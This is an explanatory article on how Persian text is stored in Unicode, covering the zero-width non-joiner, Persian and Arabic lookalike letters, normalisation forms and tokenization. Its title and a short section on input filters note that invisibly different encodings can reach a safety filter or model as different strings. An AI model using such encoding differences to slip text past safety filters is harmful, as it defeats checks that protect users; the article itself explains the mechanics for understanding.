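# Zero-width characters and lookalike letters in Persian text, and what they do to language models and text filters

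## How Persian is written and stored, and why it needs an invisible character

Persian is the main language of Iran and, under the name Dari, an official language of Afghanistan. In both countries, Persian uses an extended form of the Arabic script, which runs from right to left. Computers store it, like nearly all text today, in Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each character. The same Persian word can be stored as different sequences of numbers and still look the same on the screen. This doesn't affect readers, but a search engine may miss the word, and a language model, or a filter that checks text before the model answers, may handle it differently.

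The word کارها (*kārhā*, "tasks") consists of the noun *kār* and the plural ending *-hā*. Its plain spelling has five characters: U+06A9, U+0627, U+0631, U+0647, U+0627. Some writers separate the plural ending with an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which adds a sixth character after the third. Both versions look the same to a reader, but a program that compares their character codes finds a mismatch at the fourth position and treats them as different. Letters that look the same but have different codes also cause this kind of mismatch.

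### Numbers in the file, shapes on the screen

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character. It is usually written as "U+" followed by the number in base 16, so the Persian letter *kāf* is U+06A9. Shapes come from a font, not from the code point. A font is a set of drawings called glyphs, and a rendering program reads the stored code points and picks a glyph for each letter according to its position. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, lists this separation as one of ten design principles, called "characters, not glyphs".

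One glyph can represent several characters, and one character can have many glyphs. A font for nastaliq, the sloping calligraphic style that Persian shares with Urdu, may hold thousands of glyphs, but the stored text uses the same few dozen letters as text in any other style. In almost every Persian word, the choice of glyph depends on the neighbouring letters. Most people can ignore the difference between characters and glyphs in English, where a stored "a" nearly always appears as an "a".

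### Letters that join and letters that do not

The Arabic script is cursive even in print. *Persian Orthography* (2005) compares it to English handwriting, except that some letters never connect to the one that follows. Most letters have four forms. *Arabic & Persian Layout Requirements* (2025), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines them by the side on which the letter connects. The isolated form connects to nothing, the initial form only to the next letter (on its left), the final form only to the previous letter (on its right), and the medial form to both. In the table, a short horizontal stroke marks the connecting side.

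| Letter | Isolated | Initial | Medial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *eyn* | ع | عـ | ـعـ | ـع |
| *ye* | ی | یـ | ـیـ | ـی |
| *re* | ر | none | none | ـر |

The Persian *ye* has two dots underneath in its initial and medial forms but none in its final and isolated forms, so changing whether it joins to the next letter adds or removes the dots.

*Re* is one of seven letters that connect only to the letter on their right: ا, د, ذ, ر, ز, ژ and و. The next letter does not join to them, even in the middle of a word. The word کارها has two of these letters, *alef* and *re*, before its plural ending, so it is written in three separate pieces (کا, ر and ها).

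Unicode gives each letter one code point, whatever form the letter takes. The rendering program chooses the form using a default rule. According to W3C, two neighbouring letters join if and only if each can join toward the other. Typewriters and some older digital encodings recorded the form itself, so a typist could choose an unjoined letter in the middle of a word. Unicode text doesn't record that choice. But many Persian words, most of them compounds, contain neighbouring letters that could join but should not, so the writer has to put a character between them to override the default.

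### The non-joiner, the joiner and two kinds of space

The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ), U+200C, keeps its two neighbours from connecting and breaks up ligatures, which are single glyphs that represent two or more letters. Its counterpart, the zero-width joiner (ZWJ), U+200D, makes a letter beside it take a connecting form even if there is nothing to connect to. Persian writers need ZWJ far less often. One use is the abbreviation for dates in the Islamic calendar, a single letter *he* in its initial form, ه‍. ZWJ is also useful in lettered lists, because an isolated *he* looks very much like the Arabic digit five, as Ishida (2024) points out in *Persian Orthography Notes*.

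People confuse both characters with spaces. Their names in Iran's national character standard, ISIRI 3342, are "pseudo space" and "pseudo connection", which adds to the confusion. The following comparison is based on the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*.

| Character | Code point | Effect on joining | Effect on word and line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | U+0020 | separates letters | ends a word; a line may break here |
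| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | separates letters | none |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | produces a connecting form | none |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | none | allows a break |

The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which put no visible spaces between words. Persian spelling does not use it. An ordinary space separates Persian letters, but it also splits the word in two.

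The non-joiner has no width, but in everyday Persian it is called *nim-fāsele*, "half-space", and many people think of it as a narrow gap. The gap they see is the small opening between the end of one letter's stroke and the start of the next. RIFR's *نکته‌های نگارشی* (2020), a sheet of writing advice from an Iranian research institute, distinguishes the space between words from a smaller one inside them, and warns that neglecting the difference leads to misreading.

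### What the non-joiner does in Persian spelling

The verb می‌خواهم (*mi-khāham*, "I want") begins with *mi-*, a prefix found on a great many Persian verb forms. Standard spelling keeps the prefix unjoined but treats the whole as one word. The verb is stored as U+0645, U+06CC, U+200C, U+062E, U+0648, U+0627, U+0647, U+0645. The invisible character, U+200C, makes the *ye* of the prefix take its final form, with a tail and without dots, and makes the next letter, *khe*, start a new stroke.

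Without the non-joiner, the word becomes میخواهم. The *ye* loses its tail, gains two dots and joins the *khe*. Readers have no trouble with this spelling, but the boundary after the prefix is gone. With an ordinary space, می خواهم, the letters look the same as in the standard spelling, with a wider gap between the two parts. A program that splits text at spaces counts this as two words.

Plural endings raise the same problem. In گرگ‌ها ("wolves"), a non-joiner separates the noun from the ending *-hā*. Ishida notes that writers sometimes use a space instead or join the ending to the noun, but that they can do neither when the noun ends in the letter *he*, as in خانه‌ها ("houses"), so these nouns require the non-joiner.

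Compounds are the remaining large group of words that use the character. Mozilla's *ZWNJ test*, a page for checking how the Firefox browser renders text, includes هفته‌ها ("weeks"), موزه‌ها ("museums"), سه‌شنبه ("Tuesday"), راه‌آهن ("railway") and نرم‌افزار ("software"). A companion page has the same five words without the character, and according to a comment in its code, everything there should connect. A browser that displays the two pages identically is therefore rendering Persian incorrectly.

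Sometimes the choice between a non-joiner and a space changes a word's grammatical role. The researchers Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi give the example of *kharidāri-shode*, which is an adjective meaning "bought" when written with a non-joiner (خریداری‌شده) but a verb when written with a space (خریداری شده). The Unicode Consortium warns in its chapter on Middle Eastern scripts that ignoring or removing non-joiners in languages such as Persian produces text with a different meaning or none. That is too strong for میخواهم, which any Persian reader will understand without its non-joiner. The warning fits compounds better, because joining the letters can hide the boundary between two words.

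### Why so much Persian text lacks it

The Academy of Persian Language and Literature, Iran's language regulator, sets out the official rules for writing Persian in *دستور خطّ فارسی* (2022). This replaced an earlier version, and Nasseh and Akhlaqi (2025) compare the two in *Comparative Analysis of the New and Previous Orthography*. Few people follow the official spacing rules, even in formal writing, according to Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi (2020) in *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT*.

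The keyboard is part of the reason people leave out or misplace the half-space, or zero-width non-joiner. Alzahra University's short typing guide, *راهنمای ایجاد نیم فاصله*, gives two shortcuts for it, Ctrl+Shift+2 and Ctrl with the minus key. Anyone who has not learned one of these will type a space or nothing. Many phones have a key for the non-joiner, but it sits beside the space key, so people type a non-joiner where a space should be. Doostmohammadi and colleagues list this among the common errors.

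Writers also get little instruction in using the half-space. An article in the Academy's journal, *نگاهی به نیم‌فاصله از دریچهٔ دستور زبان و نگارش*, describes it as a fairly new typed character that came from software designers. Writing guides seldom mention it, and those that do use phrases such as "written separately", which don't make clear how it differs from a space. RIFR concedes that the smaller gap is hard to keep to with a pen, so handwriting offers little practice either.

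To see how far real usage departs from the rules, Doostmohammadi and colleagues collected 500 sentences (about 16,600 words) from Twitter, news sites and discussion forums and compared the original spacing with a corrected version. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a needed character is missing or an unneeded one is present. Ordinary spaces scored 0.93, but non-joiners scored only 0.57. The researchers deliberately picked difficult sentences, so the non-joiner score makes Persian text in general look more disordered than it is. Even so, the same writers placed ordinary spaces much more accurately than non-joiners in the same sentences.

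People writing normally therefore produce at least three stored versions of a word such as می‌خواهم. A program can infer almost nothing about a writer's intentions from an irregular or missing non-joiner.

### When the invisible character shows

A reader can notice a non-joiner only between two letters that would join by default, because there it changes their shapes. It has no visible effect between letters that would stay apart anyway.

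| Word with a non-joiner | Letter before it | Same word without it | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| خانه‌ها, "houses" | ه, joins to the left | خانهها | different shapes; a faulty spelling |
| گرگ‌ها, "wolves" | گ, joins to the left | گرگها | different shapes; a spelling in use |
| می‌خواهم, "I want" | ی, joins to the left | میخواهم | different shapes; two dots appear |
| کار‌ها, "tasks" | ر, never joins to the left | کارها | no difference |
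| آزاد‌مرد, "free man" | د, never joins to the left | آزادمرد | no difference |

The non-joiner is invisible, but it can visibly change the letters around it. In the first three rows, a careful reader can tell which version is on the page, but in the last two only a program can. A stray non-joiner at the end of a word, before a space, also makes no visible difference, because the last letter already has its final or isolated form.

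The last row comes from RIFR, whose examples of the half-space include آزادمرد and خردورزی ("exercise of reason"). In both, the first part of the compound ends in *dāl*, which always leaves a small gap on its left. A writer who has learned to look for a half-space sees one there, with or without the character. People also leave out full spaces because the words already look separate. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that they often omit the space after a letter that does not join to the next, as in وآمار for و آمار ("and the figures").

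The Unicode Consortium treats the zero-width joiner and non-joiner as requests, which a rendering program may ignore. If a program ignored them, even می‌خواهم would appear in its joined form, and some readers would not see a difference that most can.

### Tokens and input filters

A program called a tokenizer splits the stored text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and a language model receives each token as a number rather than as letters or glyphs. The tokenizer works from code points, so a non-joiner can change where it splits the text, even when a reader can't see the non-joiner.

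An input filter checks a text before a model answers it. Some filters search for particular strings. Others are classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort texts into permitted and not permitted. Both kinds process the stored text, not its appearance on screen.

The Unicode Consortium recommends that programs ignore both joining characters when searching text, except in scripts where the characters distinguish words. W3C asks that programs preserve them when storing and displaying text. A program can follow both recommendations by ignoring the non-joiner when it compares words and keeping it in the text itself. Unless a programmer has provided for this, an exact string search treats the five-character and the six-character کارها as different words.

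## Letters that look the same but have different codes

Writers may store the word کارها ("tasks") with or without a non-joiner, and its first letter, *kāf*, can also have either of two codes. A Persian keyboard layout produces U+06A9, while an Arabic layout produces U+0643, the code of the Arabic letter with the same name. Most fonts draw the two alike at the start of a word, so کارها and كارها look the same. Counting the versions with a non-joiner, the word has four stored forms that look identical.

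Letter variants are separately encoded letters that look identical, or nearly so, in some or all positions. The most important pairs in Persian are those for *kāf* and *ye*. The word کیک (*keyk*, "cake") has a *ye* between two *kāfs*, and each of its three letters can have a Persian or an Arabic code, which makes eight possible sequences. A reader can distinguish only two spellings, کیک and کیك, because the choice of code changes the visible shape of only the last letter.

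### Why Persian and Arabic have separate codes

The forms below follow the Unicode Consortium's chapter on Middle Eastern scripts. As before, a short stroke marks the connecting side.

| Letter | Code point | Isolated | Initial | Medial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian *ye* | U+06CC | ی | یـ | ـیـ | ـی |
| Arabic *yeh* | U+064A | ي | يـ | ـيـ | ـي |
| Arabic *alef maksura* | U+0649 | ى | ىـ | ـىـ | ـى |
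| Persian *kāf* | U+06A9 | ک | کـ | ـکـ | ـک |
| Arabic *kāf* | U+0643 | ك | كـ | ـكـ | ـك |

The two *kāfs* differ in the isolated and final forms, where the Arabic letter has a small mark inside its bowl and the Persian one has a slanting bar on top. In the initial and medial forms, both usually have the bar.

Persian *ye* looks exactly like Arabic *yeh* in its initial and medial forms, which have dots, and exactly like *alef maksura*, the Arabic letter for a long *ā* at the end of a word, in its isolated and final forms, which have none. The Consortium notes that this pattern surprises some native speakers of Arabic, whose *yeh* has dots in every form.

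In *Every character has a story #18*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, Kaplan (2006) describes Persian *ye* and Arabic *yeh* as one letter that two languages write in different traditions. Unicode encodes scripts, not languages, so letters with a shared origin would normally share a code. Kaplan gives the usual argument for an exception, which is that plain text carries no font information but may contain both languages and need both shapes.

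The name Ali, for example, is written علي in Arabic, with two dots under the last letter, and علی in Persian, without them. If the two letters shared a code, a sentence containing both spellings would need a change of font in the middle. In Arabic, the dotless spelling على is a different word, the preposition "on", which ends in *alef maksura*. It looks identical to the Persian name, but its last letter has a different code.

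Pashto, the other main language of Afghanistan, provides a second argument. Roozbeh Pournader points out in a comment on Kaplan's post that Pashto spelling uses both letters, one for the vowel *i* and the other for the diphthong *ay*. A program that merges the codes to standardize Persian would therefore damage any Pashto in the same collection of texts.

Digits are duplicated in the same way. Unicode has one set for Persian and its eastern neighbours, U+06F0 to U+06F9, and another for most of the Arab world, U+0660 to U+0669. Some digits differ in shape between the sets, but 1, 2 and 3 do not, so ۱۲۳ and ١٢٣ look alike even though they have no characters in common.

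### How Arabic codes get into Persian text

The simplest cause is typing Persian on an Arabic keyboard layout. The letters have the expected shapes in most positions, so the typist has little reason to notice that their codes are different.

Converting text to older encodings could change its letters. Before Unicode, programs usually stored each character as one of 256 values, using a table called a code page to match values to characters. Windows code page 1256, for Arabic script, includes Arabic *yeh* but not Persian *ye*. When a program converts Persian text to this code page, it substitutes the nearest available letter, Arabic *yeh*. Converting the file back to Unicode then produces U+064A, because the file no longer shows that the letter was U+06CC. The two conversions change every *ye* in the text, but the difference is visible only at the end of a word, where two dots appear. As Kaplan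 notes, Microsoft had in effect unified the two letters for programs that did not use Unicode.

Unicode has lacked letters that some languages need. In *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022) give the example of Torwali, a language of northern Pakistan. The last letter of its alphabet was added to Unicode two years after it was formally proposed. They found that when a letter is missing, keyboards and font converters often substitute a lookalike from another language, and that these tools take time to be updated once the right letter exists. Persian no longer has this problem, as both codes for *ye* have been in Unicode since at least 1993, but old files still contain the substitutions.

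Unicode also has codes, called presentation forms, for particular shapes of letters. For example, U+FB8E represents only the isolated form of Persian *kāf*. The Unicode Consortium included these codes for compatibility with systems that stored shapes instead of letters, and recommends using the ordinary letters to exchange text. Copying from such a system can bring presentation forms into a modern document, just as copying a name from an Arabic web page brings in Arabic codes.

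Variants are much more common in some languages than in others. In *Beyond Arabic*, Gutkin, Johny and colleagues (2023) ran a normaliser on lists of words from the web and counted how many words it altered without changing their appearance. Such changes affected about 18% of running words in Sorani Kurdish and 17% in Sindhi, but only 0.09% in Urdu. They think this is likely because Urdu has more regular spelling and stable keyboards. They call the check informal, and it did not include Persian. Still, it suggests that software accounts for much of the variation, so an Arabic code in a Persian word is weak evidence that the writer intended anything by it.

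### What Unicode normalisation merges

Normalisation rewrites text so that spellings counted as equivalent become the same sequence of code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the standard, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. Under compatibility equivalence, which is weaker, sequences represent the same abstract character or characters but may look or behave differently.

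The two forms of normalisation most relevant to Persian are NFC, which merges canonical equivalents, and NFKC, which merges compatibility equivalents as well. A program produces NFC in three steps:

1. It replaces every character that has a canonical decomposition with its parts, and repeats this until nothing more comes apart.
2. It sorts combining marks, which are signs stored after a letter and drawn above or below it, into a fixed order.
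3. It joins letters and marks again wherever Unicode has a canonically equivalent single character for the pair and does not exclude that character from composition.

The Persian word آب ("water") begins with a long *ā*, which a program can store as the single character U+0622 or as *alef* (U+0627) followed by a combining sign (U+0653). NFC normalization separates U+0622 into those two parts, puts combining marks in a fixed order, and then recombines the parts, so both versions end up as U+0622. The ordering step affects text with vowel marks. If a consonant has both a doubling sign (U+0651) and a short *e* or *i* (U+0650), the text looks the same whichever mark the writer typed first, but NFC always places U+0650 first.

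NFKC differs from NFC only in the first step, where it also uses compatibility decompositions. These cover presentation forms, so U+FB8E becomes the ordinary Persian *kāf*, U+06A9. They also cover ligatures and condensed signs, such as the single character ﷼, which an Iranian committee on typewriters devised in 1973 for the country's currency. NFKC spells it out as ریال (*riyāl*). The third step is the same as in NFC, so NFKC never turns the word back into the sign.

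| Difference in the stored text | Example | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character or a letter with a mark | U+0622; U+0627 U+0653 | merges | merges |
| Order of marks on one letter | U+0651 U+0650; U+0650 U+0651 | merges | merges |
| Presentation form or ordinary letter | U+FB8E; U+06A9 | keeps | merges |
| Currency sign or spelled-out word | ﷼; ریال | keeps | merges |
| Persian *ye* or Arabic *yeh* | U+06CC; U+064A | keeps | keeps |
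| Persian or Arabic *kāf* | U+06A9; U+0643 | keeps | keeps |
| Persian or Arabic digit | U+06F1; U+0661 | keeps | keeps |
| With or without a non-joiner | U+200C; nothing | keeps | keeps |

The last four rows follow from the procedure. Normalisation can reorder combining marks, but otherwise it can change only characters that have a decomposition or form part of one. The Unicode Consortium never gives decompositions to letters that differ by their dots, so Unicode does not treat Arabic *yeh* as a dotless *ye* plus two dots. Arabic *kāf* has no decomposition either. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, reproduces the letter's Unicode data entry in a table of Arabic letters, and the decomposition field is empty. The zero-width non-joiner has no decomposition and is not a combining mark, so both normalisation forms leave می‌خواهم ("I want") unchanged.

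Future versions of Unicode will not change this. The Unicode Consortium's stability policy requires a string of characters that already have codes to normalise to the same result in every later version, so the Consortium could not add a rule that merges the Persian and Arabic letters without breaking its policy.

NFC is safe enough that web standards recommend it for all content, but it can leave lookalike pairs unmerged. In the phrase خانهٔ من ("my house"), a small *hamza* sign above the *he* marks the link between the two words. The single character ۀ (U+06C0) looks the same as this *he* with its sign, but NFC does not merge the two because U+06C0 decomposes to a different *he*, one that Persian does not use. The Unicode Consortium therefore tells Persian writers to store U+0647 followed by the sign U+0654.

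NFKC needs more care. The annex warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to lowercasing, which helps with searching but discards information. For instance, NFKC turns 5² into 52. It could also remove boundaries within words in old Persian files. If a file separates the prefix of می‌خواهم by using the presentation form of final *ye* instead of a non-joiner, NFKC replaces that form with an ordinary *ye*, which then joins the next letter.

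### Six ways to store one Arabic word

Doctor and colleagues at Google divide the differences that remain after NFC into two groups, each with its own kind of normalisation. Visual normalisation merges different encodings without changing how the word looks. Reading normalisation changes the shape of a letter but, as Gutkin and colleagues define it, keeps the word's pronunciation and identity. Visual normalisation includes NFC, and a full reading normalisation includes both.

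One example is the Arabic word رئيس ("leader"), which has six encodings. All six begin with *re* (U+0631) and end with *sin* (U+0633). Between these letters are a *hamza* on a *yeh*-shaped base and then an ordinary *yeh*.

| Codes between *re* and *sin* | Appearance | Step that produces the standard spelling |
|---|---|---|
| U+0626 U+064A | standard Arabic | none needed |
| U+064A U+0654 U+064A | the same | NFC |
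| U+0649 U+0654 U+064A | the same | visual normalisation |
| U+0626 U+06CC | the same | visual normalisation |
| U+06CC U+0654 U+064A | two extra dots | reading normalisation |
| U+06CC U+0654 U+06CC | two extra dots | reading normalisation |

U+0626 encodes the *hamza* and its base letter as one character. It is canonically equivalent to Arabic *yeh* followed by a combining *hamza* (U+0654), so NFC converts that sequence to U+0626. Canonical equivalents must look alike and U+0626 has no dots, so a *yeh* must lose its dots before a combining *hamza*, although it keeps them with any other combining mark.

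The third encoding uses *alef maksura* as the base. That letter has no dots, so it looks the same with a *hamza* above it. The Unicode Consortium advises against this sequence and gives it no composed equivalent, so NFC doesn't change it. In the fourth encoding, the *hamza* and its base are correct, but the next letter is Persian *ye*, which has the same shape as Arabic *yeh* in the middle of a word, where it appears here.

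In the last two encodings, Persian *ye* is the base for the *hamza*. *Re* does not join to the letter after it, so the base takes its initial form. Persian *ye* has two dots in this form and, unlike Arabic *yeh*, keeps them under a *hamza*. A reader who looks closely can see the dots and will still recognise the word. NFC does not remove this difference, and visual normalisation would, by definition, have to keep the dots.

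Persian has borrowed this word, which means a head or a boss, and standard Persian stores it as رئیس, with U+0626 followed by U+06CC. This is the fourth encoding, which Doctor and colleagues describe as illegal in standard Arabic spelling. A normaliser for Arabic should therefore replace its *ye*, but one for Persian should convert the other five encodings to this one.

According to Gutkin and colleagues, their published software changes Arabic *yeh* to Persian *ye* in Persian, Urdu, Kashmiri, Punjabi and Sorani Kurdish, and does the reverse in Sindhi, Uyghur and Malay. The right code therefore depends on the language, which is hard to identify in short or mixed texts. The researchers had no reliable tool for identifying these languages in their own data. They acknowledge that some rules for the languages with little text, such as Kashmiri and Uyghur, may be based on words from another language.

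Reading normalisation can also do more than correct a stray Arabic letter. For Persian, the same software rewrites مؤسسه ("institute") as موسسه, dropping the *hamza* that formal spelling requires. This fits the definition because the word and its pronunciation stay the same, but an editor would count the result as a mistake.

### When two codes count as the same letter

Two codes can represent the same letter in one position, font or language and different letters in another. If a program replaces Persian *ye* with Arabic *yeh* in the middle of سیب ("apple"), the word looks the same. If it does this at the end of ماهی ("fish"), the last letter gains two dots, giving ماهي. Reversing the change is visual normalisation in the first word and reading normalisation in the second, even though the codes are the same.

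Doctor and colleagues list rules for Urdu that take a letter's position in the word into account. As part of visual normalisation, their program replaces Arabic *kāf* with the Persian and Urdu letter everywhere except at the end of a word, and replaces *alef maksura* with Persian *ye* only at the end. They class the general replacement of Arabic *yeh* with Persian *ye* as reading normalisation because it visibly changes some words.

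A list of lookalikes that ignores position causes errors. Persian *ye* looks like Arabic *yeh* at the beginning and in the middle of a word, and like *alef maksura* at the end, but *yeh* and *alef maksura* never look alike. A program that merges both pairs in every position therefore merges all three letters, and the Arabic name علي becomes the same string as the preposition على.

ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Arabic Script* (2025) deliberately accept this effect. The rules govern top-level domain names, the part of an address after the last dot, and they group 128 Arabic-script characters so that nobody can register a name that passes for another. They place Arabic *kāf*, Persian *kāf* and a third *kāf* from Sindhi in one set, and forbid mixing Arabic and Persian *kāf* in a single name. Another set contains *fe* (ف) and *qāf* (ق), along with two West African letters that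 resemble them. Persian readers do not confuse ف with ق, and the words برف ("snow") and برق ("electricity") differ only in that letter. The broad sets suit domain names, but using them to normalise ordinary Persian would make different words identical.

Whether these letters look the same also depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium states exactly which forms of *ye* match, but it puts the two *kāfs* in separate shaping groups, with the Persian letter in the same group as *gāf* (گ). A type designer can therefore give them different outlines even in the middle of a word. r12a's *Arabic script homographs*, a reference list of lookalikes, describes its entries as looking the same "given the right font". The appearance of the six encodings of رئيس also depends on the font. If a font fails to remove the dots from a *yeh* before a *hamza*, the second encoding looks wrong, even though NFC treats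 it as identical to the first.

Arabic and Persian have always treated the shape of *yeh barree* (ے, U+06D2), with its tail swept back to the right, as a decorative way of writing a final *ye*. A Persian calligrapher may choose it for its looks, and a font may draw U+06CC that way. Urdu made it a separate letter for the vowel *e*, with *ye* used for *i*. Swapping the two shapes can therefore change a word in Urdu but not in Persian.

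Some lookalikes differ in their number of characters. In Uyghur, a Turkic language of north-western China, ۇ (U+06C7) is a single letter for the vowel *u*. The sequence وُ looks the same but consists of the letter *vāv* (U+0648) and a combining vowel mark (U+064F). It spells the syllable *wu* in Arabic. In Persian, the mark is a pronunciation guide that writers normally leave out. r12a lists the pair among those that Unicode does not treat as equivalent.

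Doctor and colleagues are inconsistent about this pair. In their discussion of the script, they write that a program should turn the sequence into the single letter only for languages that have the letter, such as Uyghur, Uzbek and Kazakh. In describing their software, they list the same change among those for every language, as do Gutkin and colleagues in their companion paper. The narrower rule is right for Persian, because the general rule adds a letter that is not in the Persian alphabet. The general rule also makes the optional mark part of the letter, so a program that later strips vowel marks to compare words will leave ۇ instead of reducing it to و.

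## How a tokenizer turns the same-looking word into different tokens

NFC and NFKC leave the Persian and Arabic letters distinct and the non-joiner in place, so most of these hidden differences are still in the text when a tokenizer receives it. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the manual for a widely used tokenizer library, describes tokenization as a series of steps. An optional normaliser cleans up the text, an optional pre-tokenizer splits it into rough words, and a required third component cuts each rough word into pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each piece has a number, which the language model uses to look up an embedding, a list of values learned during training.

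### Two words in bytes

Many tokenizers work on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, usually written as two digits in base 16. UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, uses one to four bytes for each code point. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF, which include the whole Persian alphabet, take two. The first byte is 110 followed by the upper five bits of the code point, and the second is 10 followed by the lower six. Persian *kāf*, U+06A9, is 11010 101001 in binary, so its bytes are 11011010 and 10101001, or DA A9.

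| Spelling | Bytes, letter by letter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| کتاب ("book"), Persian *kāf* | DA A9, D8 AA, D8 A7, D8 A8 | 8 |
| كتاب, Arabic *kāf* | D9 83, D8 AA, D8 A7, D8 A8 | 8 |
| می‌خواهم ("I want"), non-joiner | D9 85, DB 8C, E2 80 8C, D8 AE, D9 88, D8 A7, D9 87, D9 85 | 17 |
| میخواهم, nothing | D9 85, DB 8C, D8 AE, D9 88, D8 A7, D9 87, D9 85 | 14 |
| می خواهم, space | D9 85, DB 8C, 20, D8 AE, D9 88, D8 A7, D9 87, D9 85 | 15 |

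The two spellings of کتاب have the same length, but their first letters have no byte in common. The bytes of Arabic *kāf* (D9 83) are closer to those of *lām* (ل, D9 84), an unrelated letter, than to those of Persian *kāf*. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, trace such mismatches to the order in which Unicode happened to number its characters.

The non-joiner takes three bytes, more than any letter in the word, because its code point is above U+07FF. Its first two bytes, E2 80, are also the first two bytes of the curly quotation marks and the long dash.

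Persian text takes more bytes than English text with the same number of characters. Land and Arnett measured an average of 1.79 bytes per character in Arabic and 1.01 in English. The Arabic average is below two because spaces take only one byte.

### What the normaliser changes

A normaliser can do more than apply a Unicode normalisation form. Many text classifiers are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In Hugging Face's online course lesson *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the normaliser of an English BERT model lowercases the text and strips its accents, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". The same accent-stripping setting would damage Persian. It would split the long *ā* of آب ("water") into *alef* and a combining sign, then delete the sign, leaving اب.

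BERT's normaliser also has a cleaning step that removes control characters, which Hugging Face's *Normalizers* lists as on by default. This step is probably why mBERT, the multilingual version, loses the non-joiner. A BERT model for Persian can keep the character, so the loss doesn't come from the model's design. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) recommends the Persian model ParsBERT v3.0 partly because it handles words with non-joiners.

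SentencePiece, a tokenizer program from Google, applies a variant of NFKC by default. According to its guide, *Use custom normalization rule*, this variant adds some extra treatment of spaces, and developers can switch normalisation off or write their own table of replacements, including deletions. The program stores the rule in the model file, so users' text goes through the same changes as the training text. NFKC keeps the non-joiner, so a tokenizer that uses NFKC and loses the non-joiner must be applying another rule.

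In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) warn that NFKC destroys spelling distinctions that matter in Persian. This is true of old files with presentation forms, but not of the letter variants or the non-joiner, which NFKC leaves unchanged. They trained separate tokenizers for 21 languages and found in early tests that NFC worked best overall. For Arabic and Persian, it also did better than no normalisation. That advantage must come from differences that NFC merges, such as whether a letter and its mark are stored as one character or two.

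### Splitting the text into rough words

Common tokenizers never form a token across a boundary set by the pre-tokenizer. Altıntaş and Raffel illustrate this with the French *l'école* ("the school"). The tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits at the apostrophe, so it can't have a single token for the whole expression. Their own French tokenizer doesn't split there and has a single token for *l'école*.

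Most pre-tokenizers use a pattern based on Unicode's character categories. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) notes that developers adopted earlier patterns without much empirical justification. It lists the main categories, which include letters, numbers, combining marks and separators such as spaces. The non-joiner is in none of these four because Unicode classes it as a format character, so its treatment depends on how a pattern handles characters outside the categories it names.

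GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a pattern that, apart from a preceding space, groups letters only with other letters, so it divides می‌خواهم into three parts: the prefix, the non-joiner and the rest of the verb. A newer type of pattern, which *Motif 3* (2026) prints in full, lets one character that is neither a letter nor a number attach to the letters after it. It divides the word into two parts, the prefix alone and the non-joiner with the rest of the verb. Under either pattern, میخواهم stays whole and می خواهم splits in two, with the space attached to the second part.

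The newer pattern suits some Persian words better than others. In گرگ‌ها ("wolves"), it groups the non-joiner with the plural ending. This sequence is so common in Persian that a vocabulary could well include it as one piece. In verbs with the prefix *mi-*, it attaches the non-joiner to the verb that follows, so the vocabulary would need one piece for the verb after a space and another for the same verb after a non-joiner.

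Combining marks cause a similar problem. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) points out that GPT-2's pattern treats them as non-letters and splits words at them. In خانهٔ من ("my house"), the pattern cuts off the small *hamza* if the writer stored it as a separate character, which the Unicode Consortium recommends. The word stays whole if the writer used the single character U+06C0 for the letter and its *hamza*.

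A tokenizer can have explicit rules for zero-width joiners and non-joiners. *Separate Before You Compress* (2026) describes such a tokenizer for Indic scripts, where these characters help form consonant clusters. The tokenizer identifies both characters by code point and keeps them in the same segment as the surrounding letters.

### Learning and applying a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most common method of building a vocabulary. Training starts from single characters or bytes, counts all neighbouring pairs in a large collection of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new piece. It repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

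Suppose that a collection of text contains کتاب 900 times with Persian *kāf* and 20 times with Arabic *kāf*, and that the tokenizer's training starts from characters.

1. The pairs ت + ا and ا + ب both occur 920 times, because both spellings contain them. The program merges one of them, say ت + ا.
2. The new piece تا stands before ب 920 times, so the program merges them into تاب.
3. Persian *kāf* stands before تاب 900 times. This merge completes the word, which is now a single piece.
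4. Arabic *kāf* stands before تاب only 20 times. In a real collection, a great many other pairs would be more frequent, and the vocabulary would probably be full before the program reached this one.

The common spelling becomes one token and the rare spelling becomes two. The difference can be larger in longer words, because a rare spelling may interrupt several frequent sequences. Vocabulary size determines how common a spelling must be to get its own token. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* explains that the merges have a fixed order, so training to a smaller size gives exactly the first part of the larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary might also include the rare spelling as a single token.

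Starting from bytes adds steps. کتاب has eight bytes and needs seven merges to become one token, while "book" has four bytes and needs three. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI system, gives this as a reason not to use byte-level BPE for Arabic.

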